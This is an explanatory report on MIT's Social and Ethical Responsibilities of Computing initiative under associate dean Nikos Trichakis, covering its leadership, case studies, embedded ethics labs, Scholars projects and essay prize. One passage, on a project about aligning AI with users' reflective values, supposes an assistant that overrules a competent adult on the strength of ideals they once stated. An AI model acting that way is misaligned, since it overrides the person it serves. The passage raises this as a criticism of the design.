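# Nikos Trichakis as associate dean of MIT's Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing

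## What SERC is and how Trichakis came to lead it

Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) is an initiative of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It brings ethical and social questions into computing courses and research. It works across all of MIT's schools, so its material reaches students of management and architecture as well as engineering. Its programs include a series of teaching case studies, student project teams, a yearly student prize and, since 2024, small research grants.

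Two professors lead SERC together as associate deans. Nikos Trichakis has been one of them since 2024. His field is operations research, which uses mathematical models to make decisions such as how to allocate scarce resources. Both of his counterparts have been philosophers, Caspar Hare until September 2025 and Brian Hedden since January 2026.

### The working group of 2019

While MIT was planning the new college, it asked several working groups to advise on parts of the design. Julie Shah, a roboticist, and Melissa Nobles, a political scientist who was then dean of humanities, arts and social sciences, chaired the group on social implications. Most of its nineteen members were professors and researchers, but MIT's chaplain and a biology undergraduate also sat on it.

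MIT had courses on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing, but Shah and Nobles (2019), in *Working Group on Social Implications and Responsibilities of Computing Final Report*, found that it lacked support for people who taught other subjects. Some computing professors added ethical material on their own, without systematic help. Instructors often felt that such material competed with required course content, and many had no contact with current research on the social effects of computing. Faculty and students also spoke of peers and supervisors who regarded ethics and policy as "a distraction from the real work".

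The group proposed that teaching should form "habits of mind and action". Students would continually practice judging the consequences of what they build, until that judgment became part of how they design. Shah and Nobles considered embedded ethics, meaning lessons and assignments inside technical courses, "far better" than the usual stand-alone ethics class, whether required or optional, presumably because habits come from repetition. MIT already taught communication skills by embedding them in the undergraduate curriculum, and the group took that as a possible model. Another was Harvard, where philosophy graduate students taught ethics modules within computer science classes.

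The group also argued that ethics alone would be too narrow, because a student with only one kind of training would miss most of a problem like privacy. Moral philosophy can help decide whether a use of personal data is proper, or whether an engineer ought to work on a system that puts privacy at risk. Social scientists study how people and markets behave under different privacy rules. Someone also has to write rules that engineers can implement, and build systems that satisfy them.

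The rest of the report lists proposals that Shah and Nobles called potential options. They ranged from first-year courses and research fellowships to a collection of case studies, statements of social impact in research proposals, and shared lounges with coffee machines where people from different departments might meet. Because these were options, it would be a mistake to fault SERC for every one it didn't carry out.

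The group's list of three ways to fail is a better standard for success. In the first, the college hands ethics to an outside unit as a service, or makes it an internal job with less prestige than technical work. In the second, MIT creates a new specialty whose scholars study the ethics of computing among themselves and don't influence teaching and research elsewhere. In the third, nothing changes and the subject stays marginal to the college's work.

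### What an associate dean does

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's founding plan, *Organizational Structure* (2020), included both the phrase about habits and the concern about isolation. It made the social and ethical responsibilities of computing one of three parts of the college's mission, alongside computing itself and computing in other disciplines. SERC was meant to change education and research across MIT, not just be a separate area of the college. The planners were particularly worried about "check the box" ethics, where a student sits through the required hours and forgets them.

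The planners gave the associate deans little formal power to prevent it. MIT's departments and programs control classes and degree requirements, and the plan did not change that. SERC was to advise on research, and the planners explicitly contrasted it with an institutional review board, which must approve studies on human subjects before they begin. So an associate dean of SERC cannot make a professor teach ethics and cannot stop a project. The job is to find willing colleagues, bring together people from departments that rarely meet, and make sure usable course material exists. Under the plan, the two associate deans would also recommend members for an advisory committee, work with the college's research labs, and deal with policymakers in government and companies.

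The first holders of the post were Shah herself and David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science who had also sat on the working group. They described their ambitions in an interview with Zimmerman (2020), *A responsible path to computing advances*. Kaiser wanted "substantial, unavoidable moments" of ethical analysis throughout undergraduate training. Shah talked about courses that computing professors would teach jointly with anthropologists or philosophers, and about building ties with local communities, since many of the people a technology affects have no say while engineers develop it. The post had no authority over the curriculum, which is in some tension with making ethical analysis "unavoidable". Kaiser seems to have recognized this, since he said that getting new content to spread through many departments was "a hard thing to do at a university".

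By the end of their term in 2022, they had worked with about 80 faculty members, and more than 2,100 students had taken courses with new SERC content in the final year, according to MIT News' *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities*. About 500 of those students took the courses outside engineering. These figures don't measure whether anyone formed a habit, but they do show that professors would adopt the material voluntarily. Trichakis later joined this operation.

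The post ranks high in the college. Under the 2020 plan, the associate deans reported only to the dean, Daniel Huttenlocher. The college had given day-to-day oversight of research labs to one deputy dean and of academic programs to another, and SERC's work involved both areas. This arrangement addresses at least part of the working group's worry about prestige. The plan now carries a notice that later practice supersedes it, so its details may no longer hold, but the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Leadership and Administration* page lists Hedden and Trichakis among the college's five leaders, with Huttenlocher at the head. SERC also has a program manager in the dean's office.

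### A humanist and a technical scholar

The college's planners split the post between two people, a scholar from engineering, science or computing and one from the humanities or social sciences, because they saw a shortage of people who understood both the technology and its social and ethical side. They committed to this arrangement "at least initially", and MIT has kept to it with every pair since.

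| Period | Humanities | Technical field |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to August 31, 2022 | David Kaiser, history of science (also physics) | Julie Shah, aeronautics and robotics |
| September 1, 2022 to early 2024 | Caspar Hare, philosophy | Georgia Perakis, operations research |
| 2024 (exact date not public) to September 1, 2025 | Caspar Hare | Nikos Trichakis, operations research; interim at first |
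| September 1, 2025 to January 16, 2026 | No one named | Nikos Trichakis |
| From January 16, 2026 | Brian Hedden, philosophy | Nikos Trichakis |

In 2020 the planners spoke of pairing a dean from the liberal arts with one from engineering, but since 2022 the technical dean has come from operations research at the MIT Sloan School of Management. The choice is understandable because MIT's Operations Research Center reports to both Sloan and the college of computing, and Perakis was its co-director when she took the SERC post. Still, neither she nor Trichakis came to SERC from a computer science department, as one might have expected for an initiative about computing.

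The humanist's post has meanwhile gone to a philosopher with more technical interests. Hare works on ethics and metaphysics. Hedden, according to MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*, holds a position shared between philosophy and electrical engineering and computer science, and has written on decision theory and algorithmic fairness. He and Trichakis therefore have more in common than the planners assumed a humanist and a technologist would. That probably makes it easier for them to work together, but it also narrows the range of disciplines in SERC's leadership, which a historian or an anthropologist would widen.

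### How the post came to Trichakis

Trichakis came to SERC because of a sudden vacancy at MIT Sloan. David Schmittlein, the school's longtime dean, stepped down in February 2024, and the provost asked Perakis to serve as interim dean. In *Interim Dean Georgia Perakis Provides Updates from Leadership*, Husband quotes her telling alumni that she got the news on a Thursday and started on the Monday. She went on leave from SERC, and Trichakis, a colleague from the same school and field, stepped in alongside Hare.

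MIT appears to have published no announcement of Trichakis's interim appointment, and no exact starting date is public. He must have started between February 2024, when Perakis left for Sloan, and July 2024, by which time MIT was calling him interim associate dean. An undated MIT catalog page lists Hare as associate dean and Trichakis as interim associate dean, and no longer lists Perakis. The word "interim" fits someone filling in for a colleague on leave whom the college might expect back.

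Perakis did not return to the post. *Bringing meaning into technology deployment*, MIT's June 11, 2025 report on a SERC research event, lists Trichakis as co-associate dean, without "interim." Perakis was still running Sloan that day. Her successor, Richard Locke, took over on July 1, according to MIT News' *Richard Locke PhD ’89 named dean of the MIT Sloan School*. So MIT had stopped treating Trichakis as a temporary replacement, at least in print, before she was free to return. Neither the exact date of the change nor the reason for it is public, though Perakis had started on the same day as Hare, and a three-year term like his would have ended that summer anyway. Trichakis was also promoted from associate to full professor during this period.

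Hare's term ended on September 1, 2025, and Hedden's appointment took effect on January 16, 2026. MIT News mentions no acting partner for the four and a half months in between and presents Hedden as Hare's direct successor. Trichakis seems to have led SERC alone during that time, which would make it the only period since 2019 when the initiative did not have two leaders. The announcement does not say how long Hedden's or Trichakis's term will last.

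### His background and what he has said in public

Trichakis is a professor of operations management at MIT Sloan, where he holds the J.C. Penney chair in management. He has a bachelor's degree from Aristotle University in Greece and master's degrees from Imperial College and Stanford, all in electrical and computer engineering. According to MIT Sloan's *Nikos Trichakis* profile, he worked in quantitative finance in London before earning a doctorate in operations research at MIT, and then joined the faculty of Harvard Business School. By spring 2017 he was teaching at MIT. Much of his research concerns the conflict between fairness and efficiency in allocating scarce resources, such as organs for transplant.

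Trichakis is an unusual ethics administrator. His profile lists no training in moral philosophy, but his 2011 doctoral thesis had fairness in its title, thirteen years before he came to SERC. His website lists "Fairness and Ethics in Analytics" first among his research interests, ahead of optimization and supply chains. He also wrote or co-wrote five teaching cases at Harvard, on subjects that include a Formula One team and infection control at a hospital.

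His general views on computing are much harder to find. The website links to popular press coverage from outlets such as NPR and *Die Welt* but lists no talk or article on AI risk or government regulation of AI. Searches in English and Greek found no interview on those subjects either. The only general remarks found are two in announcements of SERC's own events. In June 2025 he told MIT that SERC's research grants were meant to encourage bold thinking about the problems and possibilities where computing meets ethics and society. A year later, in MIT News' *The crucial human component in computing and AI*, he described SERC's mission as helping to ensure that "ethical reflection and technical progress advance together".

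In both remarks Trichakis is speaking for the initiative, and almost anyone in the post could have made them. They don't show, for example, whether he thinks AI developers should slow down or which uses of algorithms he would rule out. Kaiser was readier to take a position when he held the office. When Cambridge and Somerville were considering bans on facial recognition, he told Zimmerman that all-or-nothing solutions might not be the best course, and suggested that MIT and the residents talk it through together. Trichakis has no comparable statement on record, so his research papers are the better guide to his views on fairness.

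## Case studies and ethics lessons inside technical courses

When Trichakis stepped in for Perakis in 2024, SERC had been publishing teaching material for three years. Some of it is case studies, short texts that an instructor in almost any department can assign. The rest is built into particular courses, where a professor has added an ethical question to a lab or design assignment. Instructors had told the 2019 working group that ethics competes with required content, so SERC asked for only a small part of an existing course.

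### How SERC makes a case study

Kaiser and Shah started the series, MIT Case Studies in Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing, in February 2021. They commissioned the cases from researchers at MIT and elsewhere who already worked on the subjects. The first issue had four cases, including one by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on risk prediction in criminal justice.

An author could write a case study as a magazine-style feature, a Socratic dialogue or even a role-playing game, as long as it drew on original research. *Fostering ethical thinking in computing* (Park, 2021) describes each case as brief, with notes and references for readers who want more, but gives no word limit. Because the cases are short, an instructor can fit one into a full syllabus or combine several into a module.

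The review process was more extensive than one might expect for classroom reading. The editors collected four to six reviews of each submission, half from people in computing and data science and half from people in the humanities, arts and social sciences. Most reviewers came from an editorial board of 55 MIT faculty members and senior researchers. Undergraduate volunteers also read the drafts to judge whether students from other fields could follow them. Farid told Park that he had grown "a bit jaded" about academic review over two decades, but that this round had made the case much stronger. He was speaking as an author in a launch announcement, so his comment is weak evidence. Reviewers can check a case for accuracy and balance, but they can't tell whether students will learn from it.

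The volunteers also helped write exercises for the cases. Tanya Kant's case on targeted advertising, for instance, comes with a lab in which students explore Facebook's Ads Manager, which advertisers use to choose who sees an ad. After reading Christina Dunbar-Hester's case on open-source communities, students can draft a code of conduct for a team that shares its code online. According to MIT, each case also ends with discussion questions, and instructors are meant to use the cases as class assignments.

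SERC publishes the series free online, and authors keep their copyright. The series was meant to have two issues a year. *Ethical Computing and Practice* (2026), on MIT's free course materials site, OpenCourseWare, has cases from winter 2021 to summer 2025. The collection is dated spring 2026, so either the series has slowed down or the list is behind.

Kaiser probably still edits the series. When his term as associate dean ended in 2022, MIT News reported that he would continue to oversee it. His faculty page at MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society also lists him as series editor, but it still calls him associate dean, so it isn't reliable evidence of who edits the series today. Neither source names Hare or Trichakis as an editor. Credit for the series belongs to Kaiser and Shah, and to the authors and reviewers they recruited. Trichakis helps lead the initiative that publishes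 it.

### The experiment behind one case

Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, wrote the case "How Interpretable Is 'Interpretable' Machine Learning?" for the winter 2024 issue. Trichakis became associate dean in February 2024 at the earliest, so the case was almost certainly commissioned and reviewed before then. The keywords in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autonomous Systems and Robotics* (2026) include human experiments, robot behaviors and temporal logic, and they match an experiment that the same three researchers published in 2023.

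The experiment concerns a common claim that people can check on robots by reading the rules for their behavior. Engineers sometimes write these rules as formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. For example, G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that the quantity z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. With an F in place of the G, z has to be below 1.69 only once in that period. Some machine learning systems now produce rules like these from data. Researchers often conclude that people can interpret the rules because each symbol has an exact meaning, unlike the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

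In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

Sixty-two adults took part in a test, some from the general public and some from research groups that specialize in formal logic. Each participant looked at 30 situations in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team, whose players never moved. Each starting position came with a set of rules for blue, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. If not, they also had to say whether the rules were impossible to satisfy or allowed blue to lose. The rules appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned more for each correct answer.

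On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent. Half of the rule sets in the experiment were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50 percent.

Participants tended to err toward approval. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss, which is the dangerous mistake for anyone checking a robot. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan, when the task required them to rule out every losing one.

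Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants said they preferred the translations. Familiarity with formal logic was weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident in their answers, and about equally confident when they were wrong.

The experiment has limits. It included only thirteen experts, and even experts don't usually practice this task. No one's job or safety depended on the answers, and Siu and colleagues decline to predict how people would do with real robots. On the other hand, the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu told MIT News (2023) was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". Siu wants engineers to keep using formal rules but put more work into how they present them. The experiment supports the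 narrower point that a statement can have a precise meaning that most readers get wrong.

A class could rerun a small version of this. The instructor would show three or four rule sets, and students would answer and say how sure they are before seeing the result. A student who has confidently approved a losing robot will probably think more seriously about what a company should have to show before it calls a system interpretable, and to whom it should be interpretable. The engineer, the operator and the person the robot might hit need to understand different things.

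### Cases from Trichakis's time

In winter 2025, well after Trichakis arrived, Siu returned to the subject with three other co-authors in a case called "'Explainable' AI Has Some Explaining to Do". MIT OpenCourseWare's *AI and Algorithms* (2026) also has a summer 2025 case by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on how generative AI works and fails.

The series has also returned to AI companions. Claire Boine wrote about them from the standpoint of European law in winter 2023. Two years later, Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn wrote about the psychological, legal and technical aspects of these companions. According to a student's account in *SOC Blog 2* (2025), their case study examines the death of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot.

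Kevin Mills's summer 2025 case study is about whether social media companies should censor misinformation. Two students who posted their coursework online that November summarize his argument similarly. By their accounts, Mills argues that people depend on institutions for most of what they know, and that misinformation spreads because they have stopped trusting those institutions. He concludes that the root of the problem is social, not technological, and that censorship may deepen the division.

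*Blog 9* (2025) quotes one of the discussion questions, which asks for further examples of misinformation that seems worse now than in the past. The student in *INFO Blog 1* (2025) offered artificial intelligence, which can produce false information without anyone intending it. The answer is reasonable, but it fits poorly with Mills's argument, because a chatbot that invents a fact looks like a failure of technology. An instructor could press the student on that point. Without that challenge, students may stop at the first example that comes to mind.

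### How a lesson enters a technical course

An associate dean can't order professors to teach ethics, so embedded lessons start with professors who want them. Under Kaiser and Shah, SERC brought interested people together every semester in Dean's Action Groups, each with eight to twelve members from across MIT. Members wrote new questions for existing assignments, or new final projects, and used them in their own courses. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kaiser credits these groups with new material in courses taught by nine professors he names, in fields including political science, urban planning and computer science.

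In Introduction to Machine Learning (6.036, since renumbered 6.390), the ethics lessons were part of the weekly labs. Graduate students from computer science, philosophy, and the history and anthropology of science redesigned these labs with the course's staff. Leslie Kaelbling, who taught the course, co-wrote the result with five others.

Students do these labs in pairs and then discuss their work with an instructor, who checks it off. SERC adds a question and a discussion prompt to each lab, on subjects such as bias in data, to connect decisions that look purely technical with their effects on people. For example, a pair might train a model and then have to explain whom its errors would hurt.

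The course's own staff lead that conversation. At Harvard, whose program was the working group's model, philosophy graduate students taught the ethics modules. MIT's version is easier to run with hundreds of students, because the philosophers can write the questions once and don't have to attend each lab. But a good discussion then depends on a lab instructor who may know a lot about machine learning and very little about ethics. Shah said the team had redesigned all twelve labs, but MIT OpenCourseWare offers only four, so a professor elsewhere who wants to copy the approach has to write much of the material.

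Software Studio (6.170, now 6.1040) covers ethics more extensively. Daniel Jackson, who taught it with Arvind Satyanarayan, revised the syllabus with Serena Booth, a graduate teaching assistant who also worked on the machine learning labs. On Chalk Radio, an MIT podcast about teaching, Jackson and Booth describe three ways software can fail its users. It can work badly. It can do what the user wants while serving a hidden purpose, as a flashlight app would if it secretly sold its users' locations. Or it can harm a person or society in ways that neither the user nor the designer intended.

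Programming courses have always dealt with software that works badly, and the new material covers the other two failures. It consists of five assignments that ask students to reflect on their designs, a lecture on responsible design and a final project. Jackson and Booth also wrote an ethics protocol for students to follow as they make decisions. They introduce it early in the course, so students hear about hidden harms before they have built the product.

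Other courses use a single exercise. In Software Construction, Rob Miller and Abby Jaques have students consider a proposed change to how a social media site ranks posts. Students work out who would benefit and who would be harmed, then look for ways to reduce the harms and spread them fairly. In a course on language processing, students examine who created a dataset and how, and decide what it should not be used for.

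### How far the lessons reach

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing lists sixteen classes that have worked with SERC on such material. Half are in electrical engineering and computer science. The others include US National Security Policy, a history of attempts to quantify people, and Data, Models, and Decisions, from Trichakis's school. The list has no dates or enrollments, so it doesn't show which classes joined after 2024 or whether all of them still use the material.

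MIT's latest available count, from 2022, is more than 2,100 students in a year. A large share probably came from very few courses. Introduction to Machine Learning alone had 600 students in one semester, which Shah estimated was nearly 15 percent of MIT's undergraduates. If enrollment held steady, that semester would account for more than a quarter of the yearly total. The effort's reach therefore depends heavily on whether the next professor to teach that course likes the questions enough to keep them.

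### Ethics of Computing

In fall 2024, during Trichakis's first year, MIT began offering a full course called Ethics of Computing (6.C40/24.C40). Computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama and philosopher Brad Skow developed it and taught it together. The course has no prerequisite and carries 12 units, or about twelve hours of work a week.

The 2024 listing in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *C40 Ethics of Computing* covers privacy and property, algorithmic fairness, disinformation, AI's possible threat to human existence, and effective accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. Titus Roesler, a student in that first class, wrote a final paper on who is morally responsible when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, according to MIT's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics*.

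SERC does not appear to have created the course. MIT credits it to Common Ground for Computing Education, a separate program of the Schwarzman College of Computing for courses that cross departments, and it isn't among SERC's sixteen classes. But the two instructors the college now lists both have ties to SERC. Brian Hedden is Trichakis's counterpart there, and Manish Raghavan co-wrote a 2023 SERC case on the right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Their version of the course adds the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, and the problem of many institutions relying on the same AI system.

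The best argument for a course like this is that it gave Roesler time to learn a moral theory, apply it to a hard case and question its assumptions, which no one can do in a few minutes at the end of a lab. A philosopher also reads the paper and can tell whether its argument is good or just confidently stated.

Students choose to take Ethics of Computing, so those who do presumably care about the subject already. The machine learning labs repeatedly reach hundreds of students who would never sign up for it, while they are making the kind of decision the ethics question is about. That makes the case for the labs stronger, given the initiative's stated aim of forming habits across MIT. This argument assumes that ethical judgment is mostly a matter of noticing problems, which practice can improve. If the harder part is knowing what to do about them, a weekly prompt won't help students much,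 and the full course looks better. The two can also help each other. For example, a lab instructor who had taken Ethics of Computing would probably run a better check-off.

Enrollment counts don't show whether embedded ethics lessons or a full course works better. A useful test would give students an unfamiliar design problem a year later, without hinting that ethics was involved, and compare those who had the embedded lessons, those who took the full course and those who had neither. Asking students right after a lesson whether they found it valuable would be much easier, but their answers would be weak evidence, as was the experts' confidence in their own answers in the capture-the-flag experiment.

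## The SERC Scholars program and the student prize

SERC Scholars spend at least three hours a week on one subject for a full academic year, compared with the few minutes a week a student may spend on a SERC ethics question in a machine learning lab. MIT pays Scholars for their time, and each joins a project team under a SERC postdoc. SERC also co-sponsors a yearly essay prize, which pays the winner $10,000; entering takes much less time than being a Scholar.

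### A Scholar's year

Undergraduates and graduate students from any part of MIT can apply. They send a résumé and a cover letter, rank the year's projects, and explain in 100 words or less why they want their favorites. Places are limited, and in 2024 MIT warned applicants that they might not get their first choice. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation pays for the program, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC Scholars Program* page for 2026–27, which doesn't give the amount.

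International doctoral students with a full research or teaching assistantship can't become Scholars. Visa rules limit international students to 20 hours of on-campus work a week during term, and MIT counts a full assistantship as all 20.

Most teams meet once a week for 60 to 90 minutes. They usually read and discuss in the fall, then work on projects in the spring. Scholars from all teams also meet at regular lunches and talks, and at seminars twice a semester.

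Birced's 2025–26 syllabus for the group *Future of Jobs in the Age of Platforms, AI, and Automation* lists one or two academic texts for most weeks, such as a study of how newsrooms in the United States and France use click counts. Students brought questions, led one discussion each and had to attend at least ten meetings. They chose a case to study in October, settled on a research question in December and finished any data collection by early March. They could produce a research paper of 20 to 30 pages, or an opinion piece, podcast or video for a general audience. Three to five hours a week is not much time to do the reading and write an empirical paper of that length.

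Everyone in Birced's group also had to present a poster at the end of the year. The Scholars' poster session is part of SERC's spring research symposium, and in 2025 it shared a 70-minute slot with lunch, according to MIT's events calendar. *Bringing the social and ethical responsibilities of computing to the forefront* (Park, 2023) reported that 37 students showed posters at the first symposium, on subjects including quantum ethics and the waste computing creates. Park doesn't say how many were Scholars.

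### The postdocs who lead the teams

Leading a Scholars team is a small part of a SERC postdoc's job. According to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's advertisement *Postdoctoral Associate* (2025), postdocs spend half their time on research under two professors, a quarter on their own research, and about 20 percent, or one day a week, on SERC work, including the team. The job lasts one year and MIT may renew it for a second, so few postdocs can build on the same project for long.

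The choice of projects depends heavily on who the postdocs are. In 2024–25, three of the seven projects, on data ownership, deepfakes and gamification, had leaders from philosophy. In 2026–27, the philosophy department hosts one of the fifteen leaders. Over the same period, MIT Sloan, Trichakis's school, went from no leaders to three. The 2025 advertisement for a post shared between Sloan and an engineering laboratory lists two other professors as supervisors and doesn't mention him, so the increase may not reflect his influence.

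Postdocs have also contributed to SERC's teaching. Kevin Mills, who led the data ownership group, wrote the case study on censoring misinformation. Some years earlier, the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown helped create the Ethical Computing Protocol while he was a SERC postdoc. Computer science students use its four steps to work through a technology's social effects in manageable pieces.

### More projects and shorter hours

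The program has grown quickly since Trichakis arrived. A comparison with the 2024–25 edition of MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC Scholars Program* shows that the program's terms have also changed.

| | 2024–25 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 15 |
| Undergraduate terms | 3–5 hours a week at $15.75 | 3–5 hours a week at $16 |
| Undergraduate weekly pay | $47.25–$78.75 | $48–$80 |
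| Graduate terms | 8–10 hours a week at $25 | 3–5 hours a week at $25 |
| Graduate weekly pay | $200–$250 | $75–$125 |

Undergraduates gained at most $1.25 a week, while the most a graduate Scholar can earn in a week fell by half. MIT gives no reason for the shorter hours. One plausible reason is that the money for one graduate student at nine hours a week now pays for two at four hours. The shorter hours also put everyone on a team on the same schedule. But a doctoral student who could run a serious study in nine hours a week will probably have to choose something smaller with four.

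It isn't clear how many students the program employs. MIT News reported 60 Scholars for 2021–22, including postdocs, and no figure is available for any year since. Birced's schedule names seven or eight student discussion leaders, so that group probably had about that many members. Fifteen groups that size would total more than 100 Scholars, but one group is a weak basis for an estimate.

Both years in the table fall within Trichakis's time as associate dean, and he shares responsibility for the expansion as one of SERC's two leaders. No public source identifies who proposed the expansion or who decided to cut the graduate hours.

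### Whether the work changed

MIT's 2024–25 list of what Scholars do included writing and testing course materials with faculty, and working with outside partners "to advance AI in the public interest". The 2026–27 list includes neither task. It describes work on a project in a team that draws on all of MIT's schools.

The work probably changed before the description did. In 2021–22, graduate students in the program helped rewrite the machine learning labs. MIT's *Apply to be a SERC Scholar* (2023), the call for the 2023–24 cohort, still offered graduate students a choice between one of five projects and a faculty action group, the kind of group that wrote much of SERC's course material. The 2024–25 page dropped that choice. None of the seven projects that MIT Schwarzman College of Computing described that year was meant to produce course material. They were meant to produce reports, debates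 and research, much like the projects described for 2026–27.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)* (2026), however, still credits the initiative's teaching materials to teams that include students, though this may refer to older work or to students who aren't Scholars. Outside contacts have continued in some groups. One 2026–27 team, on the politics of AI, plans to host speakers from government, industry and social movements and to help run a conference.

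If Scholars have mostly stopped writing lessons, SERC has lost a way to reach many students. A lab question that a Scholar wrote in 2022 could reach hundreds of students every semester, far more than would walk past a poster. But the newer projects give each Scholar much longer to think about one problem.

### An experiment on political disagreement

The 2024–25 group on generative AI and democracy left the clearest record of results. Its leader, Lula Chen, was research director of MIT GOV/LAB, a political science research group. The twelve members came from MIT and three historically Black institutions: Bowie State, Delaware State and Voorhees. They met by video, spent the fall learning the subject and designing studies, and ran them in the spring.

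One team asked whether a chatbot could reduce polarization over diversity, equity and inclusion programs at work. Participants used an online discussion platform developed at MIT. One group answered prompts without any intervention, another went through a Socratic dialogue that had them reflect on their own assumptions and reasoning, and a third had to think through the perspective of someone who held the opposite view.

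MIT GOV/LAB's *Generative AI and Democracy Reading Group Presents Their Research* (2025) reports that the Socratic dialogue significantly reduced support for comments that opposed DEI. Thinking through the opposite view made no significant difference. Neither exercise significantly changed people's overall position on the issue.

The students concluded that self-questioning shows promise for softening intense opposition. That is fair, but it addresses only one side of polarization. If opponents of DEI soften and supporters don't change their views, the exercise has moved opinion in one direction, which is different from helping people understand each other. MIT GOV/LAB doesn't report whether participants came to see their opponents as more reasonable, the most direct evidence of mutual understanding. It also doesn't report the sample size, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the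 findings.

A second team showed people political news on tariffs, immigration, gun control and reproductive rights, written by humans or by AI. Neither kind significantly changed people's views. Participants' trust in a passage changed once they learned whether a human or AI had written it, which the team took as a sign that the public still distrusts AI in politics. The third team surveyed people and found that heavy users of social media were more likely to think polarization was rising. The survey can't show whether the platforms gave them that impression or whether people worried about politics spend more time online.

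This is a respectable result for a year of part-time work. The students tested their ideas on other people and reported what didn't work.

### Projects that students shaped themselves

Other groups gave Scholars a broad theme and let them find a question. Karim Nader's group on gamification asked how to keep points and rewards motivating without forgetting what they represent. A step counter, for example, can get people moving but also lead them to equate fitness with the number of steps they take.

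Dave Kmiec applied this question to the workplace. Koperniak's *SDM fellows apply systems thinking to broader challenges* describes Kmiec's project on "labor games", such as the colored lights that show Target cashiers how fast they are scanning. Emily Lauber, a Microsoft product manager studying at MIT, looked at web standards, which companies agree on and may then ignore. Lauber asked what the rules of that game are and whether a company can cheat at it. Koperniak wrote while the projects were under way, and no final paper from either appears to be public.

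Audrey Lorvo, then a senior, chose a topic further from the Big Data group's theme. The group's description mentioned criminal justice, marketing and health care, but Lorvo studied how AI might speed up research on AI itself. The project covered the social and economic consequences and how to explain them to legislators, according to MIT News' *Aligning AI with human values*. Lorvo had learned much about AI safety from a separate fellowship and from the MIT AI Alignment group. Isha Agarwal, who studied AI bias in health care as a Scholar, also came to AI safety through MIT AI Alignment, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025). In at least these two cases, SERC seems to have given students paid time for an interest they already had.

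### The better version of you

One of the 2026–27 projects, Jakob Stenseke's Aligning AI with the Better Version of You, is about which of a person's wishes an AI system should follow. Researchers in AI alignment usually try to make systems act on what people want. Stenseke's group starts from the objection that people often want one thing in the moment and another when they think about it. For example, someone may watch short videos until two in the morning and sincerely wish they went to bed earlier. A system that learns from their clicks will pick up the preference for videos but miss the wish to sleep.

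MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC Projects, 2026-2027* sets out three questions for the group. The first is what a more reflective version of a person consists of, and to whom that version answers. The second is whether AI should follow reflective values at all. The third, a technical question, is how to draw these values out of people and build them into a system. The simplest method is a system prompt, which gives a chatbot standing instructions before the conversation starts. Other methods are fine-tuning, which trains the model further, and steering, which usually means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs. The group also wants to apply the idea to the feeds that determine what people see.

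The second question looks like the hardest. Stenseke's description lists social influence among the things that distort everyday wants, but it can distort ideals too. A person may claim to want more serious news because that sounds respectable. An assistant that held its user to such an ideal would be a nuisance, and at worst would overrule a competent adult because of something they said weeks earlier. Users would at least need an easy way to change their minds. A good test would let people use both kinds of assistant for a month and then choose which to keep.

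Yi-Hao Peng's group, which trains AI to be a good teammate, has a similar problem, because there is no agreed measure of good collaboration. Its answer is to measure several things separately, including the quality of the work, what people learn and how much control they keep. Where possible, the group will also test what people can do afterward with less help. Stenseke's group could use that last test too, since if an assistant makes someone better, the improvement should presumably last after they stop using it. Both groups are on the program for 2026–27, and neither has public results yet.

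### The Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize

The prize is open to every enrolled MIT student. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, entrants write an essay of up to 3,000 words imagining how new technology could shape the world. The essay can take any form, including fiction. SERC and the School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences have sponsored the contest together since 2023, with money from MAC3 Impact Philanthropies.

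Faculty from the college and the humanities school first read the entries without knowing who wrote them. Three finalists then present their work at a spring ceremony and take questions from judges in front of an audience. According to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize* page, the winner receives $10,000, the two runners-up $5,000 each, and up to five others $500 each.

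The Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize received 65 entries in 2025, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's page on the prize. Annaliese Meyer, a doctoral student in chemical oceanography, won with "(Pre/Sub)scribe", a story about a Bluetooth-controlled bacterial supplement. The title plays on the idea of medicine that comes with a subscription.

The 2026 prize drew 60 entries, and Rachel Sava, a doctoral student in health sciences and technology, won with "Superintelligence, Superintimate". The essay is about what could happen if companies sold AI-assisted brain implants to people with no medical need for them. In *Toward a future that preserves benefits of neurotechnology for all*, Diehl (2026) describes the fear that an implant used to help someone communicate could become a device for policing thoughts. One runner-up, Strahinja Janjusevic, wrote about who owns and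 controls a prosthetic limb that takes signals from the nervous system. The other, the chemist Cordiana Cozier, proposed AI that would take some of the mental load off public defenders (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize*, 2026).

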